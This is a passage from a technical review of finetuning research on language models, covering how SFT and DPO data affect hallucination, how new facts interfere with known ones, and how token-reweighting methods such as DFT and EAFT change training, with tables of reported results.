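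Whether the larger model's labels did harm also depends on how heavily errors are penalised. With +2 for a correct answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, training on these labels gives a higher score after one and two epochs and a lower one after three, four and five.

### Preference pairs that favour fuller answers

The same argument applies to preference tuning. Judges often prefer longer and more detailed responses, and a model can learn to add detail without learning the facts it requires. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, demonstrated this with biographies by Llama 2 7B. They gave the base model retrieved documents, which made its biographies more accurate, then trained the same model on these biographies to write without documents. The training set covered 500 people and the test set another 183. The last column gives FActScore, the percentage of claims that are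 true.

| Model | True facts per biography | False facts per biography | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 14.4 | 22.0 | 39.1 |
| Base model with retrieved documents | 18.6 | 15.9 | 55.4 |
| SFT on its own biographies | 13.4 | 21.8 | 37.9 |
| SFT on the retrieval-based biographies | 13.5 | 23.7 | 35.7 |
| DPO, choosing among its own biographies by FActScore | 15.4 | 20.7 | 41.6 |
| DPO, preferring retrieval-based biographies to its own | 12.7 | 34.9 | 23.5 |

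SFT on the more accurate, retrieval-based biographies made the model slightly less accurate, and preferring them in DPO reduced accuracy much more. The number of claims per biography rose from about 37 after SFT on retrieval-based text to almost 48 after DPO, while the number of true claims fell. The retrieved facts about 500 people could not help the model write about 183 others, but it could still learn to make more claims. Preferring the retrieval-based biographies also meant preferring off-policy text, which can cause problems in DPO regardless of the facts it contains.

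Lin and colleagues then applied the lesson to general instructions with Llama 2 70B. For instructions that call for facts, their method uses the base model's own responses as SFT targets, and for the rest it keeps the human-written ones. In DPO, it adds pairs drawn from the model's own samples, preferring the response with the highest share of true facts to the one with the lowest. It drops a pair if the two responses differ too much in how well they follow the instruction. FActScore on biographies was 5.6 points higher than with standard SFT and DPO. The model won 51.2% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, so it followed instructions about as well.

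The improvement may depend on the DPO stage. When Becker and colleagues used only the SFT stage on Qwen3 4B, 34.0% of the claims in biographies had support, compared with 36.0% after ordinary SFT. A model's own responses can contain falsehoods, which SFT also reinforces. Removing the claims that Wikipedia did not support raised the figure to 37.8%, or to 42.3% if the model first expanded its draft.

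*Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) addresses a more basic problem, that the preferred response may be false. For example, a judge comparing answers to a question about Australia's capital may prefer a confident sentence about Sydney to the single word "Canberra". The paper's method, F-DPO, labels every response as factual or hallucinated and swaps the two responses if only the preferred response is hallucinated. If only the rejected response is hallucinated, F-DPO also requires a much larger margin between the two, so training pushes them apart for longer than in an ordinary pair.

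The next table shows the share of responses that a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality.

| Model | Before | Standard DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
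| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

Standard DPO made five of the seven models less factual. F-DPO improved on standard DPO in all seven, but left Gemma-2-2B worse than before any preference tuning and Gemma-2-9B almost unchanged. GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and scored the models, so they may have learned its errors, although its scores correlated well with human ones (r = 0.8). On TruthfulQA, a separate test built around common misconceptions, Qwen2.5-14B chose the correct answer to 50.0% of the questions before tuning, 47.2% after standard DPO and 58.5% after F-DPO. SFT on factually correct responses lowered the score to 39.3%.

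F-DPO checks whether a claim is true, but not whether the model knows it. It can therefore strongly favour a response full of true but unfamiliar facts, the kind of facts that did so much damage in the biography experiment. F-DPO probably succeeded partly because many of the rejected responses were deliberately corrupted versions of correct ones. Much of the difference between the two is then in the facts, and the corrupted response is unlikely to be much shorter or less detailed.

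### Teaching a model to say "I don't know"

Relabelling unfamiliar questions with "I don't know" addresses the argument most directly, because the model's best guess on such questions then becomes a refusal. But the model also refuses some questions it could have answered. If a correct answer scores +2, a wrong answer −3 and a refusal 0, refusing is worthwhile when it prevents more than two wrong answers for every three correct ones it gives up.

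By this standard, relabelling did very well on the half-Unknown set of Gekhman and colleagues, where it prevented about five wrong answers for each correct one lost. Wee and Baghdadi got a much worse ratio when they replaced the 13B model's labels with the 7B model's stricter ones. After one epoch, this prevented 493 wrong answers but lost 1,185 correct ones. After five epochs, it prevented 708 and lost 861, which is just enough to be worthwhile.

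Training a model to say "I don't know" can teach it to withhold facts that it partly knows, depending on where the developer draws the line between known and unknown. Wee and Baghdadi asked each training question once, so a fact that the model recalls with some prompts but not others could easily get the label "I don't know". Kang and colleagues' cut-off also relabels questions that the model gets right five times out of 12. These partly known facts are close to the MaybeKnown facts that were the most useful to train on in Gekhman and colleagues' experiments. The labels also fit only one base model, so copying another model's refusals may teach a model to refuse questions it can answer, as Goldberg warned.

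For long responses, the choice is less stark, because a response can leave out the doubtful claims and keep the rest. Becker and colleagues' claim-by-claim filter does this. Across 500 biographies, it reduced unsupported claims from about 9,000 with ordinary SFT to 2,000, and supported claims from 5,061 to 2,561. The model refused to write 252 of the biographies, almost all about people on whom the ordinary model hallucinated. In a test on a broader range of subjects, it also refused to write about some well-known ones.

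These refusals can make a model look more accurate than it is. Becker and colleagues report a FActScore of 76.4 for the filtered model's biographies, but their version of the score counts a refusal as fully correct, so a model that refused everything would get 100. Of the claims the filtered model made, 56.2% were supported. The developer's own instruction-tuned version of Qwen3 4B, which went through far more training, refused almost as many biographies (243) but made 6,100 supported claims in the others. Frequent refusals therefore need not make the remaining answers as sparse as the filtered model's.

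## How new facts overwrite facts the model already knew

Finetuning on unknown facts can make a model forget known ones, as well as teach it to guess. The experiment by Gekhman and colleagues did not show which property of the new facts causes this forgetting. Kaplan and colleagues repeated that experiment in a simpler form and then varied the new facts. They concluded that a new fact does the most harm when its subject resembles subjects the model already has facts about.

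### Forgetting with and without new facts

The researchers finetuned three open models on four types of question, such as which country a place is in. The training set had 8,000 HighlyKnown facts and 8,000 Unknown ones, and a control run used only the HighlyKnown ones. The table gives accuracy at the end of training on HighlyKnown facts held out from the training set.

| Model | Trained on known and new facts | Trained on known facts only |
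|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 78% | 96% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B | 85–86% | 95–97% |

The smallest model's accuracy fell 15 points from its early peak as it learned the new facts, then levelled off. The control run had only half as many weight updates per epoch, but its accuracy was not trending downward, so there is no sign that more updates would have lowered it.

Accuracy fell more on facts that the model recalled less reliably. In the smallest model, accuracy on MaybeKnown facts fell from about 64% to 43% in the mixed run but stayed at about 60% in the control run. On WeaklyKnown facts, the control run did worse, ending at 4 to 5% compared with about 14% for the mixed run. Training only on the best-known facts may make faintly known ones even harder to recall.

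### Guessing, capacity or interference

Kaplan and colleagues compare three explanations, each with its own prediction:

- **Learned guessing.** Unknown examples teach the model to guess, even on questions it could answer. Any unknown facts should then do similar damage, whatever their subjects are called.
- **Limited capacity.** The model has room for only so many facts, so new ones push out old ones. The damage should be widespread and grow with the number of new facts.
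- **Interference.** Facts about similar subjects share part of the network's internal representation, so a change to one disturbs the others. The damage should be concentrated among similar subjects.

Limited capacity can cause forgetting. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, pretrained a tiny model on so much text that it could not improve at Spanish without getting worse at English. Models with more spare capacity could learn with far less forgetting. They estimate that language models usually store 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so a model with 1.5 billion parameters can hold at least 3 billion bits. Picking one of 200 countries takes about 7.6 bits, so storing the countries in a million new facts would take about 8 million bits, or 0.3% of the total. That leaves out the bits needed to tell the places apart, and a heavily pretrained model may have little room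 left, so this estimate alone does not rule out limited capacity as a cause.

### Invented places and random identifiers

To separate the explanations, Kaplan and colleagues taught the 1.5-billion-parameter model the country of each invented place. The places had either name-like labels such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena) or random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The question, countries and training procedure were the same for both kinds, and the model learned all the new facts in every run.

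Training on a million facts about name-like places reduced accuracy on held-out known facts by 39 points from its peak. The same number of facts about identifiers reduced it by about 4 points, and smaller sets lowered it by between 0 and 4. Training on either kind of fact rewards the model for answering without knowledge and requires it to store the same number of countries, so neither guessing nor capacity alone can explain such a large gap.

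A graded test makes it less likely that the model simply learned a separate rule for strings beginning with "Loc_". The researchers replaced one or two tokens of each invented name with tokens from the identifiers, and trained on 10,000 facts of each kind. Before any finetuning, they also measured the cosine similarity between the model's representations of the new names and those of real cities. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.

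| Subject of the new facts | Similarity to real cities | Fall on held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Invented name, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Invented name, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Invented name | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Forgetting rises step by step with the similarity between the new facts and those the model already knew. This similarity existed before finetuning, so the forgetting cannot have caused it. The evidence comes from one small model and one type of question.

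Changing the answers made little difference. When the researchers replaced the countries with invented country names or random labels, a million facts about name-like places still caused a drop of 38 to 41 points, and a million about identifiers still caused a drop of 4.

The identifiers were the strings least like the pretraining text in these experiments, whether measured by overlap or perplexity, but they did the least harm. Even identifiers paired with random labels, which made the target unfamiliar too, were almost harmless. New facts that resembled stored ones caused the damage. A developer who filtered out high-perplexity examples would probably have removed the harmless ones and kept the harmful ones.

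The test included no questions that the model could never answer, so none of this refutes the findings on such questions. A model trained on a million identifiers might well name a country for any new identifier, as Kang and colleagues' best-guess account predicts, and still place Milan in Italy. The result is harder to reconcile with Ghosal and colleagues' proposed mechanism, in which training on unfamiliar subjects makes a model ignore the name in all questions with the same wording. The identifiers were unfamiliar and the wording was identical, so that mechanism should have caused forgetting here too.

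### How one new fact changes an old one

Kaplan and colleagues explain the role of similarity with an associative memory, a simplified model of how a network stores facts. It works as follows:

1. Each subject has a key **k**, the vector that represents it inside the network, and each answer has a vector **u**.
2. The memory is a matrix W with one term for every stored fact: W = Σ **u**(answer) **k**(subject)ᵀ.
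3. The score of answer y for subject x is **u**(y) · W**k**(x), and the model gives the answer with the highest score.
4. A training step on a new fact raises the score of the target answer in proportion to 1 − p and lowers every other score in proportion to its own p, where p is the answer's current probability.

Applied to W, with a learning rate η, that step adds

ΔW = η [**u**(new answer) − **ū**] **k**(new subject)ᵀ

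where **ū** is the average of the answer vectors, weighted by the model's current probabilities. To find the effect on an old fact, we multiply this change by the old subject's key:

change in score of y for old subject = η × **u**(y) · [**u**(new answer) − **ū**] × **k**(new subject) · **k**(old subject)

The last product is the overlap between the two keys. If the keys are perpendicular, the product is zero, and the old fact is unaffected however large the rest of the expression is.

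A small example with invented vectors has two answers, Italy (1, 0) and Greece (0, 1), and one stored fact, that Milan is in Italy. Milan's key is (1, 0), so its scores are 1 for Italy and 0 for Greece. The model now trains on the claim that Bergadena, with key (0.8, 0.6), is in Greece. Because Bergadena's key is close to Milan's, the model starts by favouring Italy, with scores of 0.8 and 0 and probabilities of 0.69 and 0.31. The bracket in the formula is therefore

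(0, 1) − (0.69, 0.31) = (−0.69, 0.69)

The overlap with Milan is 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.8. With a learning rate of 1, Milan's score for Italy falls by 0.69 × 0.8 = 0.55, and its score for Greece rises by the same amount. The table compares this with the same step on an identifier whose key is further from Milan's.

| New fact | Key | Overlap with Milan | Milan's score for Italy | Milan's score for Greece |
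|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Bergadena is in Greece | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Loc_fcfb46ee is in Greece | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.28 | 0.84 | 0.16 |

Either step is enough for the model to learn its new fact, but only the one on Bergadena moves Milan to Greece.

In a real network the steps are far smaller and the new places are in many countries, so their effects on Milan partly cancel. What remains grows with S, the sum of the squared overlaps between Milan's key and all the new keys. Forgetting becomes more likely as this ratio falls:

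margin / (η √(S/d))

The margin is the stored answer's lead over its closest competitor, and d is the number of dimensions. The formula explains why more name-like places do more damage. It also fits the larger losses on MaybeKnown facts, which presumably have smaller margins.

The measured similarities fit the formula less well. If we use them as the overlaps, a million identifiers give a value of S about 40 times that of 10,000 invented names (1,000,000 × 0.45² against 10,000 × 0.71²), yet the identifiers caused less forgetting. Kaplan and colleagues intend the account to predict only which conditions cause more forgetting, but here it predicts the wrong one. One possible reason is that all the representations share a common component, which raises every cosine without making particular facts interfere with each other. The derivation also treats the keys as fixed, whereas the representations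 of held-out places moved during training, by about 11% in cosine distance with invented names and 5% with identifiers. The graded experiment is therefore stronger evidence for interference than the formula.

### Lost facts and hidden facts

Some of this forgetting may not overwrite the old facts. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) studied a similar associative memory in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* and found two processes of forgetting, one of which leaves the old facts in place.

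Researchers pretrained a small transformer on facts about two groups of invented people, with the answers for each group drawn from a separate list. They then finetuned it on new people whose answers all came from the second list. Recall of facts about the first group collapsed before the model had learned the new facts. As the model learned them, recall partly recovered, even though the first group never reappeared in training. It then slowly declined.

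The collapse happens because all the keys have something in common, so early updates push every old representation in the same direction, towards the new answers. This shared shift hides the old facts but leaves the differences between them largely intact. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shift interferes with them, and training partly reverses it. The reversal depends on normalisation, which rescales each representation to a standard length. The slow decline comes from changes specific to each fact, which keep adding up. When the researchers subtracted the shared shift from the model's scores, only the slow decline remained.

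They found the same collapse and recovery in OLMo 2 1B, an open pretrained model, after finetuning it on invented people. When they finetuned it on real products and their manufacturers, recall of old facts never recovered during training. But most of the old facts returned when they removed the single strongest direction from the change to each weight matrix, while removing a random direction had no effect. So much of the apparent overwriting had only hidden the facts, at least in this model. The early collapse resembles the one Zucchet and colleagues saw in their small model.

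Some apparent forgetting is only a change in how the model answers. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Saying*, finetuned Llama 3.1 8B on medical multiple-choice questions with explanations. The model's exact-match accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 65.0% to 44.0%, while its scores on several multiple-choice tests barely changed. In a sample of 300 questions that the model had answered correctly only before finetuning, 77% of the new answers failed because of their format or length. When the prompt included four solved examples, the finetuned model answered 90% of the 300 correctly.

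Format is less likely to explain the results of Kaplan and colleagues, because they trained and tested on the same kind of short answer and saw no such loss in the control run. They accept, though, that interference may damage recall without erasing the fact.

### Leakage between questions

Interference can also depend on the wording of the question. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, university and major subject. They first taught Qwen2.5-1.5B the facts about 2,000 of these people, half for use in finetuning and half for testing, and kept the other 1,000 unknown to the model. When every finetuning question about one attribute concerned unknown people, accuracy on that attribute for the test people fell by more than half. Accuracy on the other attributes and on real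 questions from Wikidata fell less.

The damage depended most on whether the finetuning data also included known examples of the same attribute. Without them, a small number of unknown examples did much more damage. The overall share of unknown facts in a dataset can therefore be a poor predictor of the damage.

The researchers then trained the model on reasoning questions about unknown people and tested it on variants of those questions about people it knew. The variants differed in wording, meaning or both.

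| Wording of the test question | Meaning | Share of tokens in common | Fall in accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 1.00 | 25.6 |
| Similar | Same | 0.97 | 18.8 |
| Similar | Different | 0.89 | 16.6 |
| Different | Same | 0.62 | 6.7 |
| Different | Different | 0.52 | 5.9 |

The damage depended far more on similarity in wording than on similarity in meaning. This fits the interference account if a fact's key includes both the question's wording and the subject's name.

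Like Ghosal and colleagues, Dang and colleagues attribute the errors to weaker attention to the person's name, and accuracy and attention did fall together. When Dang's team penalised changes in the attention layers' outputs, the model lost much less accuracy on the affected attribute and on the Wikidata questions. But attention to the names on the Wikidata questions fell even further than without the penalty, so weaker attention cannot be the whole explanation.

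*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, a thesis by Ren (2025), gives a related account of how training on one example changes a model's predictions for another. In Ren's analysis, the effect depends on how similar the two examples are and on the gap between prediction and target, much as in the formula for Milan and Bergadena. Ren finetuned several small models on 5,000 prompts and responses, and tracked the probability of various responses to 500 of the prompts. Rewordings of the correct response became more likely at first and then less likely. But the response to a different training prompt kept becoming more likely, even though it didn't answer the question.

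Ren attributes the mismatched response's rising probability to two effects. The response resembles the correct one, and the model is also training on it directly, under its own prompt. The second effect carries over more strongly when the two prompts are similar. The probability of good responses from outside the training set rose and then fell, so a general preference for the style of the data does not explain the pattern. Ren hypothesises that this process explains one kind of hallucination, in which a model takes a phrase from one context and uses it in another. A rising probability does not show that the model would ever give the wrong response.

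### Surprising answers in unrelated contexts

Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, did observe misplaced answers. They inserted one odd text at a time into ordinary finetuning. After training on a passage that associates joy with the colour vermilion, a model said that polluted water can be vermilion, and used the word for sand and human skin too. The researchers call this priming, and measure it by how many times more likely the keyword becomes after unrelated openings on the same theme:

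priming = average of [P(keyword) after training / P(keyword) before training]

Across 1,320 texts, the best predictor of priming was the keyword's probability in its own text before training. Texts caused priming when this probability was below about one in a thousand, and very little when it was above. The pattern appeared after just three presentations of a text. Priming was much weaker when the test openings were about another theme, such as jobs instead of colours.

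Surprising text did more harm in the priming experiment, but this may not contradict the identifier experiment, because a different part of the text was surprising. The identifier experiment used surprising subjects, which had little in common with the places in the test questions, while the priming experiment put surprising answers in passages of ordinary English that shared a theme with the test openings. The two outcomes also differ, since a word can become many times more likely without displacing the correct answer.

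The associative-memory formula does not explain the threshold, because the push towards a new answer is proportional to 1 − p, which only rises from 0.9 for a probability of one in ten to almost exactly 1 for one in 100,000. Surprise still seems to contribute to priming. When Sun and colleagues rewrote the worst texts to lead up to the keyword gradually, the keyword's probability rose and median priming fell by 75% in PaLM-2 and by about 50% in Gemma and Llama. They could not identify the mechanism. Priming grew with memorisation of the text in PaLM-2, but not in the other two models.

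They also found that discarding the largest 8% of the weight changes reduced median priming in PaLM-2 by 96%, while the model still learned the inserted text.

### Freezing layers and self-distillation

Kaplan and colleagues tested remedies for forgetting that either train only some of the weights or train all of them but limit how the model changes. The table gives results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model on the original mix of known and unknown facts.

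| Method | New facts learned | Held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Training only the feed-forward layers | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Training only the attention layers | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Penalty on distance from earlier weights | 94.9% | 80.9% |
| LoRA (best setting) | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

When only its attention layers were trained, the model learned almost no new facts but still learned the question format, with 95% accuracy on the known training facts. Training smaller parts of the feed-forward layers gave intermediate results, and the more new facts the model learned, the more old ones it lost. The same choice of layers may not work for larger models. For the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, the researchers report that training all the attention weights did not limit learning enough, and that they had to train only one type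 of attention matrix to get the same protection against forgetting.

Self-distillation lets the model learn the new facts too. The procedure is:

1. Train the model for one epoch on known facts, so that it learns the format.
2. Freeze a copy of it as the teacher.
3. Train on known and new facts together, with a penalty on the KL divergence from the teacher's predictions to the model's.

Accuracy on held-out facts ended about 2 points below its 93% peak, compared with 15 points for ordinary SFT. The two larger models kept about 95%. When the teacher was a copy frozen before the first epoch, the model learned new facts more slowly and did worse on old ones than with a later copy, perhaps because the penalty also held back learning of the format.

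A penalty on the weights limits the size of an update, regardless of which old facts the update will disturb. The KL penalty limits changes to the model's predictions, where interference causes forgetting, and protecting one fact also helps protect others with similar keys. In a test with 10,000 name-like places, applying the KL penalty only to the teacher's 76 most probable tokens kept forgetting to about 3 points. Applying it to 76 random tokens left forgetting at about 10 points, no better than ordinary SFT.

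Chen and colleagues used a similar penalty on Wikipedia text while training on medical questions. The penalty raised TriviaQA accuracy from 44.0% to 51.6%, recovering about a third of the drop from the original 65.0%. Training on the same text with ordinary next-token targets lowered accuracy to 32.9%, so exposure to general text does not explain the gain.

Another option is to change the order of the data. Dang and colleagues trained first on unknown facts and then on a small set of known ones. When the known facts made up 20% of the data, the model was more accurate on the test people than one trained on the same examples in random order, and nearly as accurate as one trained only on known facts.

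Ordinary instruction data gives a less dramatic picture. Kaplan and colleagues also tried both remedies in their Alpaca experiment.

| Method | AlpacaEval win rate | Held-out facts before | Held-out facts after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 50.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 82.1% | 85.2% |
| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 81.7% | 86.0% |

Ordinary SFT's accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 86.9% after three epochs, then fell by 7.4 points. It finished 2.6 points below the base model, a difference of six of the 229 test questions. Self-distillation finished 13 questions ahead of ordinary SFT. Self-distillation's higher win rate means little, because the untrained model's score varied by two points between evaluations.

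## Large gradients and unstable training

Researchers use the word "instability" for at least four different problems in finetuning:

- The training loss spikes or diverges.
- Runs that differ only in their random seed, which sets things like the order of the examples, give very different results.
- The model's predictions drift far from the base model's, which KL divergence can measure.
- The model loses general abilities that the finetuning data don't exercise, such as programming or following instructions.

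The claim that distant data make training unstable is about the loss, but most recent experiments measure general abilities, which can collapse even when the model fits its training data without trouble.

### The gradient of the SFT loss

Training moves the weights according to the gradient of the loss, so a very unlikely target token doesn't necessarily cause a large update. The loss on that token, −ln p, has no upper limit, but its gradient with respect to the logits is bounded.

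A language model first computes a score, or logit, z for every token in its vocabulary. It then converts the scores into probabilities:

p(k) = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j)

For a target token y, the loss is therefore

loss = −z_y + ln Σ exp(z_j)

The slope of the second term with respect to any score z_k is p(k), and the first term adds −1 for the target only. Written for all tokens at once,

gradient = p − e

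where p is the list of predicted probabilities and e is the one-hot vector, which has a 1 for the target and a 0 for every other token.

Suppose the target has a probability of 0.01. If a single rival has 0.98 and one other token has the last 0.01, the gradient has a length of

√(0.99² + 0.98² + 0.01²) ≈ 1.39

If the remaining probability is instead spread evenly over 99 other tokens, the length is

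√(0.99² + 99 × 0.01²) ≈ 0.99

The loss is 4.6 in both cases, but the gradient is 40% larger in the first because training also has to lower the high probability of a competing token.

This gradient's length cannot exceed √2 (about 1.41), which it approaches as the model puts all its probability on one wrong token. If all the remaining probability is on one other token, cutting the target's probability from one in a hundred to one in a million triples the loss but lengthens the gradient by less than 2%. In the Toledo example, the base model gave "Punta" a probability of 0.25, and the gradient's length was already 0.94.

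Any larger effect must therefore come through the parameters or through many updates. To get the gradient on each weight, training multiplies p − e by the sensitivity of the scores to that weight, which has no fixed limit. Gradients from many tokens can also add up if they point the same way. The AdamW optimiser, which most of the experiments below use, divides each weight's update by a running average of the size of its recent gradients. Doubling every gradient therefore doesn't double the steps, but a sudden jump in gradient size can still produce a large step.

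The two cases differ more in how far the scores must move than in the size of the gradient. When one rival token has probability 0.98 and the target has 0.01, the model must close a gap of ln(0.98/0.01), or 4.6, between their scores to make the target its top choice. When the probability is spread evenly, there is no gap, and the smallest step is enough. The gradient from a confidently rejected token is not much larger than the gradient from other unlikely tokens, but it stays large for more training steps.

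### SFT as reinforcement learning

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, reach a more alarming figure by rewriting SFT as reinforcement learning. They imagine the model sampling a response and receiving a reward of 1 if it matches the target exactly and 0 otherwise. To recover the SFT gradient, they have to give each match a weight of one over its probability:

SFT gradient = −average over samples of [reward × (1/p) × gradient of ln p]

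A target with a probability of 0.01 gets a weight of 100. They argue that such weights lead to disproportionately large gradients and unstable training.

The weight alone doesn't imply large, unstable gradients. If the target has a probability of 0.01, its weight is 100, but the model would sample it only once in a hundred tries, so on average the weight contributes 0.01 × 100 = 1. An algorithm that actually sampled responses this way would be very noisy, because on average 99 of every 100 updates would be zero and the other would be a hundred times too large. SFT avoids this noise by taking the target from the dataset, and the size of its gradient with respect to the scores stays below 1.41. Wu and colleagues describe the reinforcement-learning view as purely a theoretical lens.

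Their remedy, dynamic finetuning (DFT), multiplies each token's loss by the token's current probability, which the program treats as a constant. In the example with one strong rival, this shrinks the gradient from 1.39 to 0.014. They finetuned five models on 100,000 worked mathematics solutions and averaged accuracy over five tests. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 15.9% before finetuning, 18.0% after SFT and 31.6% after DFT. For Llama 3.1 8B, the scores were 1.0%, 6.3% and 11.0%.

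These large gains are in accuracy on the target task, which is not one of the four kinds of instability. DFT could be better for reasons unrelated to the size of SFT's updates. On most tests, DFT took Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B past SFT's best accuracy within 10 to 20 updates. That is very quick for learning new mathematics, so DFT may mostly strengthen solutions the model already favoured.

### Tokens the model confidently rejects

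DFT gives every token with a probability of 0.01 the same small weight, whether the model is unsure or confident in another answer. Diao and colleagues argue that only the confident conflicts, the tokens with low probability and low entropy, do serious damage. Leaving these tokens out of the loss in a pilot experiment nearly eliminated the decline in general abilities on their benchmarks. They conclude that confident conflicts are the main cause of the decline, but they report no control run that left out an equal number of other tokens.

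Their full method, entropy-adaptive finetuning (EAFT), replaces the mask with a weight between 0 and 1:

weight = entropy over the 20 most probable tokens / ln 20

A result from Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, makes it easier to see what such weights do. Multiplying a token's loss by a weight w has the same effect on the gradient as leaving the loss alone and asking for less. Instead of a probability of 1, the update aims for

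w + (1 − w) × current probability

The next table applies this to the two worked cases, where the target starts at 0.01.

| Method | Gradient length, one strong rival | Gradient length, even spread | Probability aimed for, one strong rival | Probability aimed for, even spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1.39 | 0.99 | 1 | 1 |
| DFT | 0.014 | 0.010 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| EAFT | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 1 |

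DFT hardly trains on either token. EAFT trains fully on the one the model is unsure about.

Diao and colleagues tested this by training three instruction-tuned models for ten epochs on 19,000 mathematics problems, with correct answers written by the much larger Qwen3-235B. The general score is a model's average on MMLU, IFEval (following precise instructions) and CLUEWSC (working out what Chinese pronouns refer to).

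| Method | Qwen3-4B: maths | Qwen3-4B: change in general score | Qwen2.5-32B: maths | Qwen2.5-32B: change in general score | GLM4-9B: maths | GLM4-9B: change in general score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before finetuning | 68.3 | – | 43.8 | – | 34.5 | – |
| SFT | 69.4 | −4.6 | 66.5 | −3.2 | 40.1 | −6.0 |
| SFT with a KL penalty | 69.0 | −1.5 | 53.6 | −3.9 | 36.7 | −6.1 |
| DFT | 63.5 | −3.0 | 55.3 | −4.1 | 36.4 | −8.4 |
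| EAFT | 69.3 | −1.0 | 65.5 | −1.1 | 39.4 | −3.9 |

EAFT kept the most general ability in all three models and learned nearly as much mathematics as SFT. But the headline result for Qwen3-4B depends largely on one test, CLUEWSC, where SFT lowered the score by 10.7 points. SFT lowered MMLU by only 0.6 points and IFEval by 1.5. The model also had little to learn, since SFT improved its mathematics by only 1.1 points. When the same model learned to use software tools, its general score fell by 6.3 points with SFT and 3.6 with EAFT, but EAFT achieved only a third of SFT's small gain in tool use.

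Some confident conflicts are useful training data. Diao and colleagues found that many are names, such as "Jayden", or rare technical terms. When they removed the 15% of tokens with the lowest entropy, Qwen3-4B's mathematics score dropped to 65.6, below its score before finetuning. They acknowledge that EAFT also protects confident mistakes. For example, a model that confidently gives Belmopan as the capital of Toledo District would learn the right answer very slowly.

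### Disagreements over token weights

In *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) compared the same methods and got almost the opposite ranking. They trained LoRA adapters for one epoch on NuminaMath-CoT, a public set of worked solutions, starting from models without instruction tuning. Their general score averages three tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: maths | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: general | Qwen3-4B-Base: maths | Qwen3-4B-Base: general |
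|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before finetuning | 10.0 | 39.3 | 22.0 | 43.9 |
| Ordinary SFT | 21.9 | 41.0 | 20.0 | 48.2 |
| DFT | 37.5 | 41.0 | 34.7 | 45.6 |
| EAFT | 22.7 | 41.7 | 19.8 | 48.4 |

The average general score rose with every method, so EAFT had no decline to prevent. DFT was far ahead in mathematics, whereas in the experiments by Diao and colleagues it learned less than SFT. One likely reason is the difference in starting models. Diao and colleagues used instruction-tuned models that could already solve problems well and had to learn whatever the training solutions did differently, which is what DFT ignores. A base model can gain a lot by producing its own best solutions more reliably.

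Whether DFT's weighting improves on SFT also depends on the data. Xie and colleagues compared the two on ten combinations of model and dataset, and DFT's weighting had the higher accuracy in eight. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it reached 37.3% against SFT's 23.9% after training on NuminaMath-CoT, but only 32.2% against SFT's 40.6% after training on OpenR1, another set of mathematics solutions. It also had lower accuracy than SFT on medical reasoning with Llama 3.1 8B, at 38.6% against 47.4%. Xie and colleagues suggest that strict imitation works better when the training responses closely match the answers the test requires. Their own method also gives unlikely tokens little weight, but compensates by training the model on the predictions of an instruction-tuned teacher. It had the highest average in all ten settings, which supports the idea that DFT discards information the model could have used.

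Other methods give unlikely tokens more weight. Ruan and colleagues' remedy for over-memorisation did this and improved accuracy on other benchmarks. *Self-Specialized Teachers for Domain Post-Training* (2026) proposes training a specialist teacher by giving each token a weight that rises with the base model's loss on it. The reasoning is that a specialist response is mostly familiar phrasing, and the few tokens the base model predicts badly are the facts and decisions it needs to learn.

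Unlikely tokens can be a problem even when the model writes them itself. In reinforcement learning, a response with a correct final answer may contain a stray mistake, and training then rewards the mistake too. Lou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens*, reduce the reward for tokens that are much more surprising than the model's entropy would lead one to expect:

excess surprise = −ln p − entropy

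In the worked example with one strong rival, this is 4.6 − 0.1 = 4.5. With an even spread it is zero, so the token keeps its full reward. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the average over eight tests rose from 28.6% with the standard algorithm to 31.8%, while a competing method that damps tokens with disproportionately large gradients reached 29.3%. Lou and colleagues also report steadier performance over long training runs, which is closer to the everyday meaning of stability, but their evidence comes from reinforcement learning, not SFT.

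### Limiting drift directly

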